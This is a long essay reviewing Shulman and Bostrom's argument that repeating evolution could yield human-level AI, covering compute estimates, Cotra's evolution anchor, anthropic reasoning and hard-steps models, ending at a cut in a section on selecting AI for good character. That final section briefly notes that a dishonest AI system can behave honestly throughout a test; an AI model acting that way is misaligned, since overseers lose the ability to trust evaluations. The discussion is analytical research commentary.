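The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises and another about hardware, that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the searching that natural selection did to produce human intelligence. The conclusion is that engineers who run genetic algorithms on them will then produce human-level intelligence, among other things.

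Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. They spend most of the paper on the second, that the evolution of intelligence was "non-hard", meaning roughly that intelligence evolves on most planets with life. This is difficult to establish because people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if that almost never happened. If its evolution was hard, an engineer might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets to get one success, which would take far more computing power. The estimates below assume that one planet is enough.

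### Why the problem-difficulty argument needs optimism about engineers

Even if evolution found intelligence without much luck, it doesn't follow that engineers can. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and relatively easy for people. People have theory, planning and foresight, but evolution has huge populations and a very long time, which matter more for some problems. For example, no engineer has built a machine that can feed itself, heal small wounds and reproduce, as a housefly does.

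So the third premise needs some reason to think that engineers are good at this kind of problem, or soon will be. Shulman and Bostrom say that this reason has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, and they leave open whether there is one. They also point out that too much optimism about engineers makes the argument superfluous, because someone who expects AI researchers to solve even problems too hard for evolution doesn't need to know whether intelligence was hard to evolve. The argument can only change the mind of someone who trusts engineers to solve a problem that evolution solved without extraordinary luck, but not a much harder one.

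The comments in McCarthy's files point out that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", which helps the engineers. Evolution has to work through small changes to animals that can already survive, while a designer can start from scratch, so there may be easier routes to intelligence that evolution could never have taken.

### Counting the neurons

Shulman and Bostrom check the hardware premise with arithmetic, first deciding how much of evolution an engineer would have to repeat. Computers run on electricity, so an engineer need not evolve the chemistry that gives cells their energy, though a large part of past selection may have gone into it. On one view, the insights relevant to AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Starting there leaves far fewer organisms to consider, since about 4 to 6 × $10^{30}$ bacteria and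 other simple cells are alive today, but only about $10^{19}$ insects.

Counting animals would still give the wrong measure. In an evolutionary algorithm, scoring the candidates usually takes the most computation, and scoring a candidate for intelligence plausibly means simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons. A fruit fly has about 100,000, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Giving every insect a fruit fly's brain, which they consider an overestimate, yields

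$$10^{19}\ \text{insects} \times 10^{5}\ \text{neurons} = 10^{24}\ \text{neurons}.$$

They multiply this by ten to allow for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and so on, which gives $10^{25}$. Humans add little to the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than $10^7$ people with fewer than $10^{11}$ neurons each, or less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. It is measured in operations per second, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Shulman and Bostrom want to simulate the whole billion years in one year, so the simulation must run $10^9$ times faster than life. With $10^{25}$ neurons, each operation per neuron per simulated second therefore requires $10^{25} \times 10^9 = 10^{34}$ operations per real second. The table applies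 this to their figures.

| How the simulation treats neurons | Operations per neuron, per simulated second | Operations per second for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| As groups, without modelling each one | 1 to 10 | $10^{34}$ to $10^{35}$ |
| As very simple units | 1,000 | $10^{37}$ |
| With realistic electrical behaviour (the Hodgkin–Huxley model) | 1,200,000 | about $10^{40}$ |
| As many connected compartments, each with its own electrical behaviour | about $10^{9}$ to $10^{10}$ | about $10^{43}$ to $10^{44}$ |

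### An error of about a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is too low by a factor of 1,000. Their least demanding method needs one operation per neuron per second, which comes to $10^{34}$ for $10^{25}$ neurons. One guess is that they subtracted the three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for this method twice. Another is that they calculated the lower end with about a thousand neurons per insect and no allowance for other animals, which also gives $10^{31}$.

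Correcting the figure strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed $10^{16}$ operations per second, and ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. A century at that pace brings about fifteen tenfold improvements, from $10^{16}$ to $10^{31}$. That almost exactly reaches the lower end Shulman and Bostrom state, although they say a century of such progress would not close the gap. With the correct lower end of $10^{34}$, their claim holds comfortably, because reaching it would take about 120 years and reaching the upper end nearly 190.

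### Cotra's evolution anchor and the training runs of 2026

AI researchers usually measure training by total operations, not operations per second. A year has about 3 × $10^7$ seconds, so Shulman and Bostrom's year-long rerun would take between 3 × $10^{41}$ and 3 × $10^{51}$ operations. Their uncorrected lower end would give 3 × $10^{38}$.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate eight years later, when she was trying to forecast how much computation it would take to train AI able to transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considers several biological quantities as guides. One of them, the "evolution anchor", is the amount of computation that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. She puts the first neurons about 600 million years ago, which is roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. For a typical ancestor she takes a nematode, a tiny worm whose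 nervous system she credits with 10,000 operations per second, and she assumes that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time:

$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}.$$

This is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The agreement is partly luck, because Cotra counts far more animals with far smaller brains and assumes a different amount of computing power per neuron.

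Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to check Cotra's figure by estimating how many operations the sunlight reaching the Earth could have powered. Their upper limit was 6 × $10^{40}$ operations assuming the efficiency of a human brain, and 2 × $10^{40}$ assuming that of a whole human body. These limits look much too low. About 3 × $10^{33}$ joules of sunlight have reached the Earth in 600 million years, and a brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second on 20 watts could do about $10^{47}$ operations with that energy. Limits more than a million times lower must leave out nearly all the sunlight, so they give Cotra's figure little support.

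The training runs of 2026 are far smaller. The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × $10^{26}$ operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly $10^{27}$ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cotra's anchor is a hundred trillion times larger. At her rate of $10^{25}$ operations per second for all animals together, GPT-6 Astra's training corresponds to about a hundred seconds of evolution.

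The gap is closing much faster than Shulman and Bostrom's trend implied. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, whereas that trend, a tenfold rise every 6.7 years, is only about 1.4-fold a year. If fivefold growth continued, a training run would reach $10^{41}$ operations in about twenty years. But that growth depends heavily on companies buying more chips each year, and they can't keep increasing their purchases at this rate for another two decades unless the world economy becomes much larger.

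### What an engineer could do better

Nobody would want to repeat evolution exactly as it happened. Natural selection was never aiming at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which it was a wasteful method of producing it:

- Much of it went into unrelated traits, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Intelligence has costs, including more energy and slower growth, which often outweigh its benefits to the animal.
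- In very dangerous surroundings animals die before learning can pay off, so selection for learning is weak.
- Populations get stuck with designs that no small change improves, where an engineer would notice and find a way around.
- The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and evolution makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

An engineer could instead breed for intelligence directly, using tests that gradually get harder so that each small improvement earns a better score. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably much larger than they needed to be, since their size depended on how many animals the environment could feed. Survival is also a noisy test, because a clever animal can easily die by accident. Both estimates begin with the first nervous systems, so they already exclude the computation needed to evolve metabolism, and it can't be subtracted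 again.

Shulman and Bostrom think these improvements could remove many orders of magnitude from the computing power needed, but they say they can't estimate how many. For all they know, it could be 5, 10 or 25. The table shows how this changes the corrected totals.

| Saving | Lower estimate (total operations) | Upper estimate (total operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × $10^{41}$ | 3 × $10^{51}$ |
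| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × $10^{36}$ | 3 × $10^{46}$ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × $10^{31}$ | 3 × $10^{41}$ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × $10^{16}$ | 3 × $10^{26}$ |

If the savings were 25 orders of magnitude, even the upper estimate would be within reach of a 2026 training run, and the lower estimate would be hundreds of times below the 18 quintillion (1.8 × $10^{19}$) operations that Parekh reports for GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018. If the savings were ten orders of magnitude, the lower estimate would still be about 30,000 times larger than the biggest run of 2026. The hardware premise therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the savings, which nobody knows. Shulman and Bostrom accept this and say that, without an estimate of the savings, a defender has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

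Cotra tried to estimate from existing AI systems how much less computation training might need than evolution did. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, less than one second's worth of evolution. If AI training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which resembled tiny jellyfish. She put only a 10 percent probability on needing about as much computation as evolution used, and another 10 percent on needing more. Her comparison shows that training can be far more efficient than evolution at producing a particular skill, but evolution also had to produce animals that cope with a great many situations.

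### How much of the world to simulate

Both estimates cover only the computation needed to simulate brains. Shulman and Bostrom point out that simulated animals would also need simulated surroundings, which the physical world provided for evolution. A sceptic might insist that general intelligence will evolve only in a world very like the one our ancestors lived in. If that world had to be accurate down to its smallest particles, simulating it would be completely infeasible. Letting the candidates live in the real world as robots would avoid the need to simulate their surroundings, but they would have to live in real time, and important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

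Shulman and Bostrom think this is too pessimistic. They doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is a close copy of nature. An artificial environment could, for example, reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight, and could measure a candidate's ability with far less computation than it takes to simulate its brain for a lifetime. AI programs were already learning in simple games and in worlds made of mathematical symbols.

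Sempere (2022) raised the problem again in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network, and a simulation of evolution likewise has to compute what the animals see and touch. Sempere gives examples of possible environments ranging from the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × $10^{11}$ operations per second, to an entire planet with an atmosphere. One reply in the Forum discussion was that evolving AI might mean playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time, in which case the environment would take up no larger a share of the computation than in other kinds of training.

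Who is right depends largely on whether the animals can share a world. Cotra's estimate allows $10^{25}$ operations for each second of simulated time. Sempere mentions a weather supercomputer that performs 6 × $10^{16}$ operations per second, so simulating a single planet with weather of that quality would add almost nothing to the total. But weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks far too big to capture the details that matter to a worm. Spread over the Earth's surface, Cotra's estimate comes to about 20 billion operations per second for each square metre, and a world that needed more than that would take more computation than all the brains in it. Giving every worm its own copy of Minecraft would multiply the total by about 50 million.

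Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to estimate the computing power needed to simulate the environment but made little progress. The simulation's necessary level of detail depends on what makes intelligence evolve, and nobody understands that well enough to estimate the level of detail needed.

### What gradient descent has changed

AI has become highly capable through gradient descent, without anyone repeating evolution. Chalmers listed machine learning and artificial evolution as separate routes to AI, and the evolutionary methods now in use mostly start from models already trained by gradient descent. Progress has not slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines the results of many tests.

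The conclusion of the problem-difficulty argument is therefore much easier to believe than it was in 2012, even for someone who thinks current systems still fall short of humans in some areas. But the support comes from the systems themselves. Shulman and Bostrom said that optimism about engineers would need evidence from outside the evolutionary argument, and that enough such evidence would make the argument superfluous. Something close to this has happened. The success of engineers also doesn't show that intelligence was non-hard for evolution, since engineers could have succeeded even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion.

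Engineers also had an advantage over evolution because language models learn from text that people wrote, which is a vast record of what evolved brains can do. Moravec's aeroplane builders could watch birds fly, but a language model trains directly on the products of human intelligence. This doesn't count against the conclusion, which is about what engineers can do in the world as it is. However, $10^{27}$ operations doesn't measure how much computation it would take to produce intelligence starting from a simple net of nerves.

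The argument from evolutionary algorithms is no closer to being tested. It requires more computing power than is available, unless engineers can make the search far more efficient than natural evolution. The success of gradient descent is little evidence of how much more efficient they could make it, because Shulman and Bostrom were asking about a search that works by variation and selection.

The amount of computation needed to repeat evolution matters less than it once did, because developers can build capable AI without evolving it from scratch. It would matter mainly if gradient descent failed to produce some important ability. Cotra's evolution anchor assumes that there might be such an ability, for example learning new skills from very little experience, and that training AI to have it would take about as much computation as evolution used. For the many things AI can already do, her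 estimate was at least a hundred trillion times too high.

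## Shulman and Bostrom on what our own evolution can show

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may not, by itself, be evidence for this assumption. They compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, simple brains can improve by small steps until they reach the human level, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that human-level intelligence evolves on only 1 in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that studies its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, because planets where this didn't happen have no observers.

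This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. Shulman's slides illustrate it with sonar, which evolved in bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably find themselves on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it isn't. The same inference fails for intelligence, because nobody could find themselves on a planet where intelligence had never evolved.

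The objection works only if the universe is big enough. If only $10^{24}$ planets had life, Hard Intelligence would make it almost certain that nobody existed anywhere, so the fact that somebody exists would seem to be strong evidence against it. In an infinite universe, or a large enough finite one, even the rarest event happens somewhere, and some cosmological theories describe such a universe.

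### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading views with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each in a separate room, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. The rooms are numbered from 1, and nobody can communicate with anyone else. Everyone knows these rules. You are one of these people, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

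The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is whatever group one counts oneself as drawn from, such as humans or intelligent beings. Before you learn your room number, SSA gives heads and tails equal odds, since everyone is in your situation either way. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. So after you learn the number,

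$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\frac12 \times 1}{\frac12 \times 1 + \frac12 \times \frac{1}{100}} = \frac{100}{101}.$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours, other things equal, hypotheses on which many observers exist. You apply this by multiplying the probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it who can't tell their situation from yours, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. Before you learn your room number, tails gets a hundred times the weight of heads, because it puts a thousand people in your situation instead of ten. Once you know that you are in the first ten rooms, each outcome has ten people in your situation, and the odds are even.

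One of Shulman's examples shows the appeal of SIA. A radio show flips a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is much more likely. SIA treats existing as similar to getting the call. A critic can reply that the cases differ because a person whose phone stays silent still exists and could notice the silence, while a person who was never created could not notice anything.

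One problem with SSA is that its answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the discovery leaves the odds even. The choice of reference class hardly matters under SIA, because a wider class gains weight from its extra observers but loses exactly as much because your own observations make up a smaller share of the total.

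SSA supports the objection when applied to evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member lives where intelligence evolved, whether its evolution was easy or nearly impossible. The fact that humans evolved therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis.

### What the Self-Indication Assumption implies

Under SIA the objection fails. Non-hard Intelligence predicts about $10^{1000}$ times as many planets with observers like us as Hard Intelligence does, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now consider Non-hard Intelligence $10^{1000}$ times as likely. Hardly any evidence could outweigh this. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, even if everything else we know made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, a follower of SIA should still be happy to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

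SIA gives less support to the hypothesis that intelligence evolves very easily, because only observers in a situation like ours count, and our planet took about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation. If intelligence always evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arose as late as ours. SIA might therefore favour an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence usually takes several billion years to evolve and does so on many planets with life, but not all.

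We also see no aliens. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever combination of barriers prevents dead matter from turning into civilisations visible across space the "Great Filter". Because SIA gives more weight to worlds with many observers like us, it also gives more weight to barriers that come after intelligence. Perhaps civilisations nearly always destroy themselves, or travel between the stars is practically impossible. Even someone who at first gave such explanations only a 0.1 percent chance would end up preferring them to the idea that intelligence is rare. On this view, intelligence can still evolve easily, but the outlook for civilisations afterwards is gloomier.

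Bostrom's simulation argument adds another complication. He had argued that if computer simulations of brains can be conscious, an advanced civilisation could create far more simulated people with our experiences than evolution ever produced. Under SIA, even a small initial credence in this becomes near certainty that we are simulated, and the apparently empty galaxy may then be part of the simulation. The number of observers like us would depend mainly on how much of the universe's matter and energy civilisations use for computing. One civilisation that fills a galaxy could run about as many simulations as a thousand sharing it. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, provided that most of these resources are still used, but it still gives Hard Intelligence a negligible chance.

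Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some readers will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little biological evidence. SIA also has the uncomfortable consequence that anyone who gives the slightest probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory that every planet has an absurdly large number of copies on "other planes", because the number of observers would outweigh the theory's implausibility. Defenders of SIA can accept these consequences and treat the premise as secure, but everyone else has to look at the details of evolutionary history.

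### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, the selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors acquired everything they needed to produce us. If other animals separately evolved some of the same abilities, which biologists call convergent evolution, that is evidence about how hard those abilities are to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny worm with an extremely primitive nervous system, also an ancestor of earthworms, rather than the hydra-like animal Moravec had imagined. Octopuses still evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket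 of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors.

Before learning about these animals, one might have suspected that complex learning or tool use was the great barrier. They make that unlikely, and since the chance that intelligence is hard is the sum of the chances of all the ways it could be hard, removing some of those ways lowers the total. But several others remain:

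- Animal intelligence may not scale. Chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody can extend their methods to everything else that people do. An octopus's brain might likewise work in a way that could never develop into anything like a human mind.
- All these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once. The first neurons may have been an extraordinary stroke of luck.
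- The ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes evolved in many separate lines, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Something equally obscure may have prepared all these lines for intelligence.
- They also share a planet. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs removed an obstacle to bigger brains on land, then crows and elephants benefited from the same accident as we did and are not independent evidence.

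Only one species has crossed the gap between a crow's intelligence and a human's, which might suggest that crossing it is hard. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to cross may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, and no other hominid survives. If this is typical, most civilisations will find themselves alone on their planet even if intelligence evolves easily.

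In his slides, Shulman reduces this to three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach from the wormlike ancestor. There may be a hard step between animals such as crows or chimpanzees and humans. Or the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, and we find it in our past because observers could arise only where that had happened. Either of the last two would weaken the evolutionary argument, and animal behaviour alone can't rule them out.

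### Carter's argument from our late arrival

The physicist Brandon Carter saw the timing of our evolution as a reason for pessimism. In Shulman and Bostrom's version of his argument, intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve, and the Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years in total before the ageing Sun makes it too hot. These periods are surprisingly similar, given that one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars.

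Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve if it had unlimited time. Biologists can't calculate this, and it could be anything from millions of years to many times the age of the universe, so it would be a coincidence if it were close to the lifetime of a planet. If the typical time is much shorter than the planet's lifetime, we should have arrived much sooner. For example, if intelligence had a constant chance of evolving each year and took 100 million years on average, the probability of waiting at least 4 billion years would be $e^{-40}$, or about 4 in a billion billion. If the typical time is much longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must produce it within the planet's lifetime. Observers then have no reason to expect that they arrived early.

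So Carter concluded that intelligence is probably very unlikely to evolve on any given planet like ours. His argument assumes a constant chance per year and a very broad initial spread of possible times for intelligence to evolve. Someone who already had good reason to expect it to take a few billion years would see no coincidence to explain.

### Hard steps and picked locks

Carter also suggested that the improbability came from a few "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as steps toward intelligent observers that were unlikely to happen in the time available. Hanson found that when all the steps are completed in time, the hard ones take about equally long on average, however hard each one is. He imagined someone with one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, where the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone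 fails, and we hear only about those who succeed.

LessWrong's page *great filter* gives the average time each lock takes in successful attempts. The two easiest locks take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours, close to their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours, the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, and 0.24 hours is left over at the end. One cannot tell from the successful times that the last lock is ten times as hard as the one before. If the last lock took a million years on average, its time in successful attempts would still be about a quarter of an hour.

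The reason is that a step that normally takes much longer than the available time is about equally unlikely to happen at every moment. Among the successes, every arrangement of the hard steps in the right order is then equally probable, as if someone had thrown $n$ darts at random at the available period. The difficulty of each step affects how often success happens but cancels out of the timing. The chance that a successful planet finishes all $n$ steps by time $t$, out of a total period $T$, is the chance that all the darts land before $t$:

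$$P(\text{finished by } t \mid \text{finished by } T) = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

Hanson assumed that the Earth had 1.1 billion years of habitability left. With about 4.5 billion years gone, $t/T = 4.5/5.6$, or 0.80. For seven hard steps the formula gives

$$\left(\frac{4.5}{5.6}\right)^7 \approx 0.22,$$

which agrees closely with Hanson's own figure of 21 percent. Only about a fifth of successful planets with seven hard steps would have produced intelligence as early as the Earth did. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of steps. Its last column compares how probable our actual arrival date is with how probable it would be if there had been a single hard step.

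| Hard steps | Successful planets at least as early as Earth | Average time left over (billion years) | Probability of our date, relative to one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 22% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.00000003% | 0.06 | 0.00000004 |

Four or five hard steps fit the date best, but only slightly, and twelve fit about as well as one. Published estimates vary accordingly. Carter first proposed one or two, when he thought the Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years, and later proposed five or six. Shulman gives a range of zero to seven in his slides. The date rules out hundreds of hard steps, because a planet that needed so many would almost always finish them just before it became uninhabitable.

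The same reasoning limits how many hard steps can be recent. If there were seven and the last was the arrival of human-level intelligence, the other six should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those six fell within the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is less than 1 percent. But the chance that any fell within the roughly 600 million years since the first neurons is about 58 percent, so another hard step could easily have occurred early in the history of brains.

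### What the timing means for engineers

The timing limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A single step that succeeds on one planet in $10^{1000}$ would leave the same record as one that succeeds on one planet in a hundred. Limiting the number still helps the evolutionary argument. On Hanson's model, the human brain needed at most a few extremely lucky inventions, and ordinary selection did everything in between. Engineers would therefore not have to find hundreds of such inventions.

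It also matters where the hard steps fell. Shulman points out that a hard step in the evolution of multicellular life would be no obstacle to AI, because engineers already have computers and don't need to reinvent it. A hard step in the design of early nervous systems would be more troublesome, although people can dissect animals and study how their neurons work. Shulman adds that if the last stretch from ape to human was easy, human-level AI might arrive with little warning after AI at the level of a chimpanzee or a mouse.

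Shulman and Bostrom describe a kind of bad luck that can't be detected with the model. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that most designs can't scale up to human intelligence. If the first design to appear prevents others from evolving, only planets that happen to start with a good one will produce observers. The timing on those planets would look normal. Engineers could get stuck in a similar way, but they are better than evolution at abandoning a design and starting again.

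Shulman and Bostrom find that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while SSA offers "a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support". The moderate support comes from ruling out many particular ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, and it depends on the view that the difficult part of designing AI corresponds to what evolution did after the first nervous systems. They conclude that observation selection effects "do not cripple" either version of the evolutionary argument, but say that without SIA the available evidence is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

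### Later statistical work

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put Carter's argument into a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of possible waiting times and updates their probabilities using the fossil record. They allowed the average waiting times for the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence to range from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, giving every order of magnitude equal weight. Before they included the fossil dates, there was an 18 percent probability that the rates were high enough to give a planet like the Earth a better than 1 percent chance of producing intelligence in time. Including the dates reduced that probability from 18 percent to 0.03 percent.

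The apparent strength of this evidence against easy intelligence depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The fossil dates rule out very short waiting times, but beyond a certain point they fit long and extremely long ones equally well, just as the lock-picker's times do. The odds that intelligence has a better than 10 percent chance of evolving reach even only if one assumes from the start that no step takes longer than about 4 billion years on average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unrealistically strict. They also report that adopting SIA would reverse their result.

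An AI engineer can skip three of their four steps. The fourth matters most for the evolutionary argument, and for that step they have a possible mechanism but no direct evidence. Human language depends on an ability to combine words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, without limit. If this ability required a particular combination of genetic variants that were useless on their own, its evolution might have needed enormous luck. Other researchers think language evolved gradually, as eyes did, because each improvement was useful.

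A finding about life in general may have little bearing on AI, and research on the origin of life is an example. Life appeared on Earth within about 700 million years of the first oceans. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) points out that if intelligence always takes nearly 4 billion years to evolve from the first life, observers will find that life started early on their planet, however rare an early start is. It estimates the timescales for life and intelligence together and still favours a rapid origin. A rapid origin would make microbes on other planets more likely, but if anything it slightly weakens the AI argument. If our evolution needed a given amount of luck and little of it went into starting life, more of it must have come later, nearer to brains.

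Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, challenge the claim that few hard steps can be recent. Hanson's model assumes that a completed step stays completed, but an asteroid could wipe out the species that carried it. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall added such setbacks to the model and found that vulnerable steps then tend to occur close together in successful histories. A lineage that goes a billion years between two vulnerable steps will probably lose the first before it reaches the second.

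If complex animals are easier to wipe out than simple ones, hard steps should also come closer together towards the present. That resembles the Earth's record, where the spread of animals, the move onto land, large brains and language all fall within roughly the last 15 percent of life's history. Several of these could then have been hard steps, whereas the simpler model allows one or two. Shulman and Bostrom knew of this objection but thought that, at plausible rates of catastrophe, longer periods would offset the effect by giving hard steps more chances to occur. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall weaken one of the two reasons for thinking there were few recent hard steps, but they don't show that there were more.

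Carter's basic inference has held up better. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) agrees that our arrival near the end of the Earth's habitable period is evidence that life rarely develops into intelligence, but calls this evidence weak. It also suggests that the conclusion may not depend on how broadly one defines intelligence, which would remove some of the worry about choosing a reference class.

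### Were there any hard steps?

The most direct challenge to the model comes from Earth scientists. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had said it was difficult to think of a reason why intelligence should arrive long after its natural time. Mills and colleagues answer that we arrived late because the Earth couldn't support us earlier. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need more than half of today's level of oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for about the last 9 percent of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need far less oxygen, but for roughly the first half of that history there was too little even for them.

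Defenders of hard steps often point out that the candidates, such as the origin of complex cells, happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. The first organisms to acquire an ability may fill the niche and keep out later ones, or change the environment so that it can't evolve again. Other origins may have left no trace. Biologists long thought that a cell had only once swallowed a photosynthetic bacterium and made it a permanent part of itself, giving rise to all algae and plants. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if a similar group had arisen and died out a billion years ago, nobody would ever have found out.

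Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. If they are right, that helps Shulman and Bostrom's premise, because a delay caused by the atmosphere would not be evidence that brains were hard to evolve, and software doesn't need a breathable atmosphere.

In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any single step might have had to wait for the right conditions. But the big changes in the history of life are roughly evenly spaced, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time the Earth has left. The hard steps model predicts this pattern, which he thinks would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. He also thinks that Mills and colleagues don't explain why we see no aliens. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, published the same year, Watson also counts the absence of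 aliens as evidence for the model.

Both explanations can also be partly true. Hanson says that if even one hard step remains, the model applies to whatever time is left after subtracting the delays. Suppose the first 2.4 billion years were spent waiting for oxygen. That leaves 3.2 billion years for the hard steps, of which 2.1 billion have passed, and the share of planets that would finish seven steps this early falls from 22 to about 5 percent. The average time left over would then fit two hard steps better than four. Shulman and Bostrom had already made the general point that built-in delays make the limit on hard steps stricter.

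Mills and colleagues want to test their view by looking at other planets. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets, then photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen were probably not hard. But AI engineers can skip those steps. Evidence about the step from animals to people would have to come from signs of technology on other planets, and nobody has found any.

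## Proposals to select AI systems for good character

A breeder can select for what a system can do or for what it tends to do. Searches such as AlphaEvolve select for ability, which is hard to fake, because a program that correctly multiplies two matrices in 48 multiplications has the ability being tested. Honesty, docility and care for people are dispositions, so they concern what a system does when it could do otherwise, including when nobody is checking. A dishonest system can give honest answers throughout a test, and a more capable one can do this more convincingly. Good behavior also doesn't establish that a system has the goals its breeders wanted.

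The dispositions that people want also differ. A docile system helps its user even if the user is planning a fraud, whereas a system that cares about people might refuse. Chalmers thinks it would be prudent to make AI care about obeying human commands as well as about human survival and well-being.

There would be no need to select AI systems for good character if it came with intelligence. According to Chalmers, a system can combine any degree of intelligence with any values if Hume was right. If Kant was right, a more rational system will also have better values, but its designers will have less control over them. The proposals below don't assume that Kant was right.

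### Chalmers on the values of evolved systems

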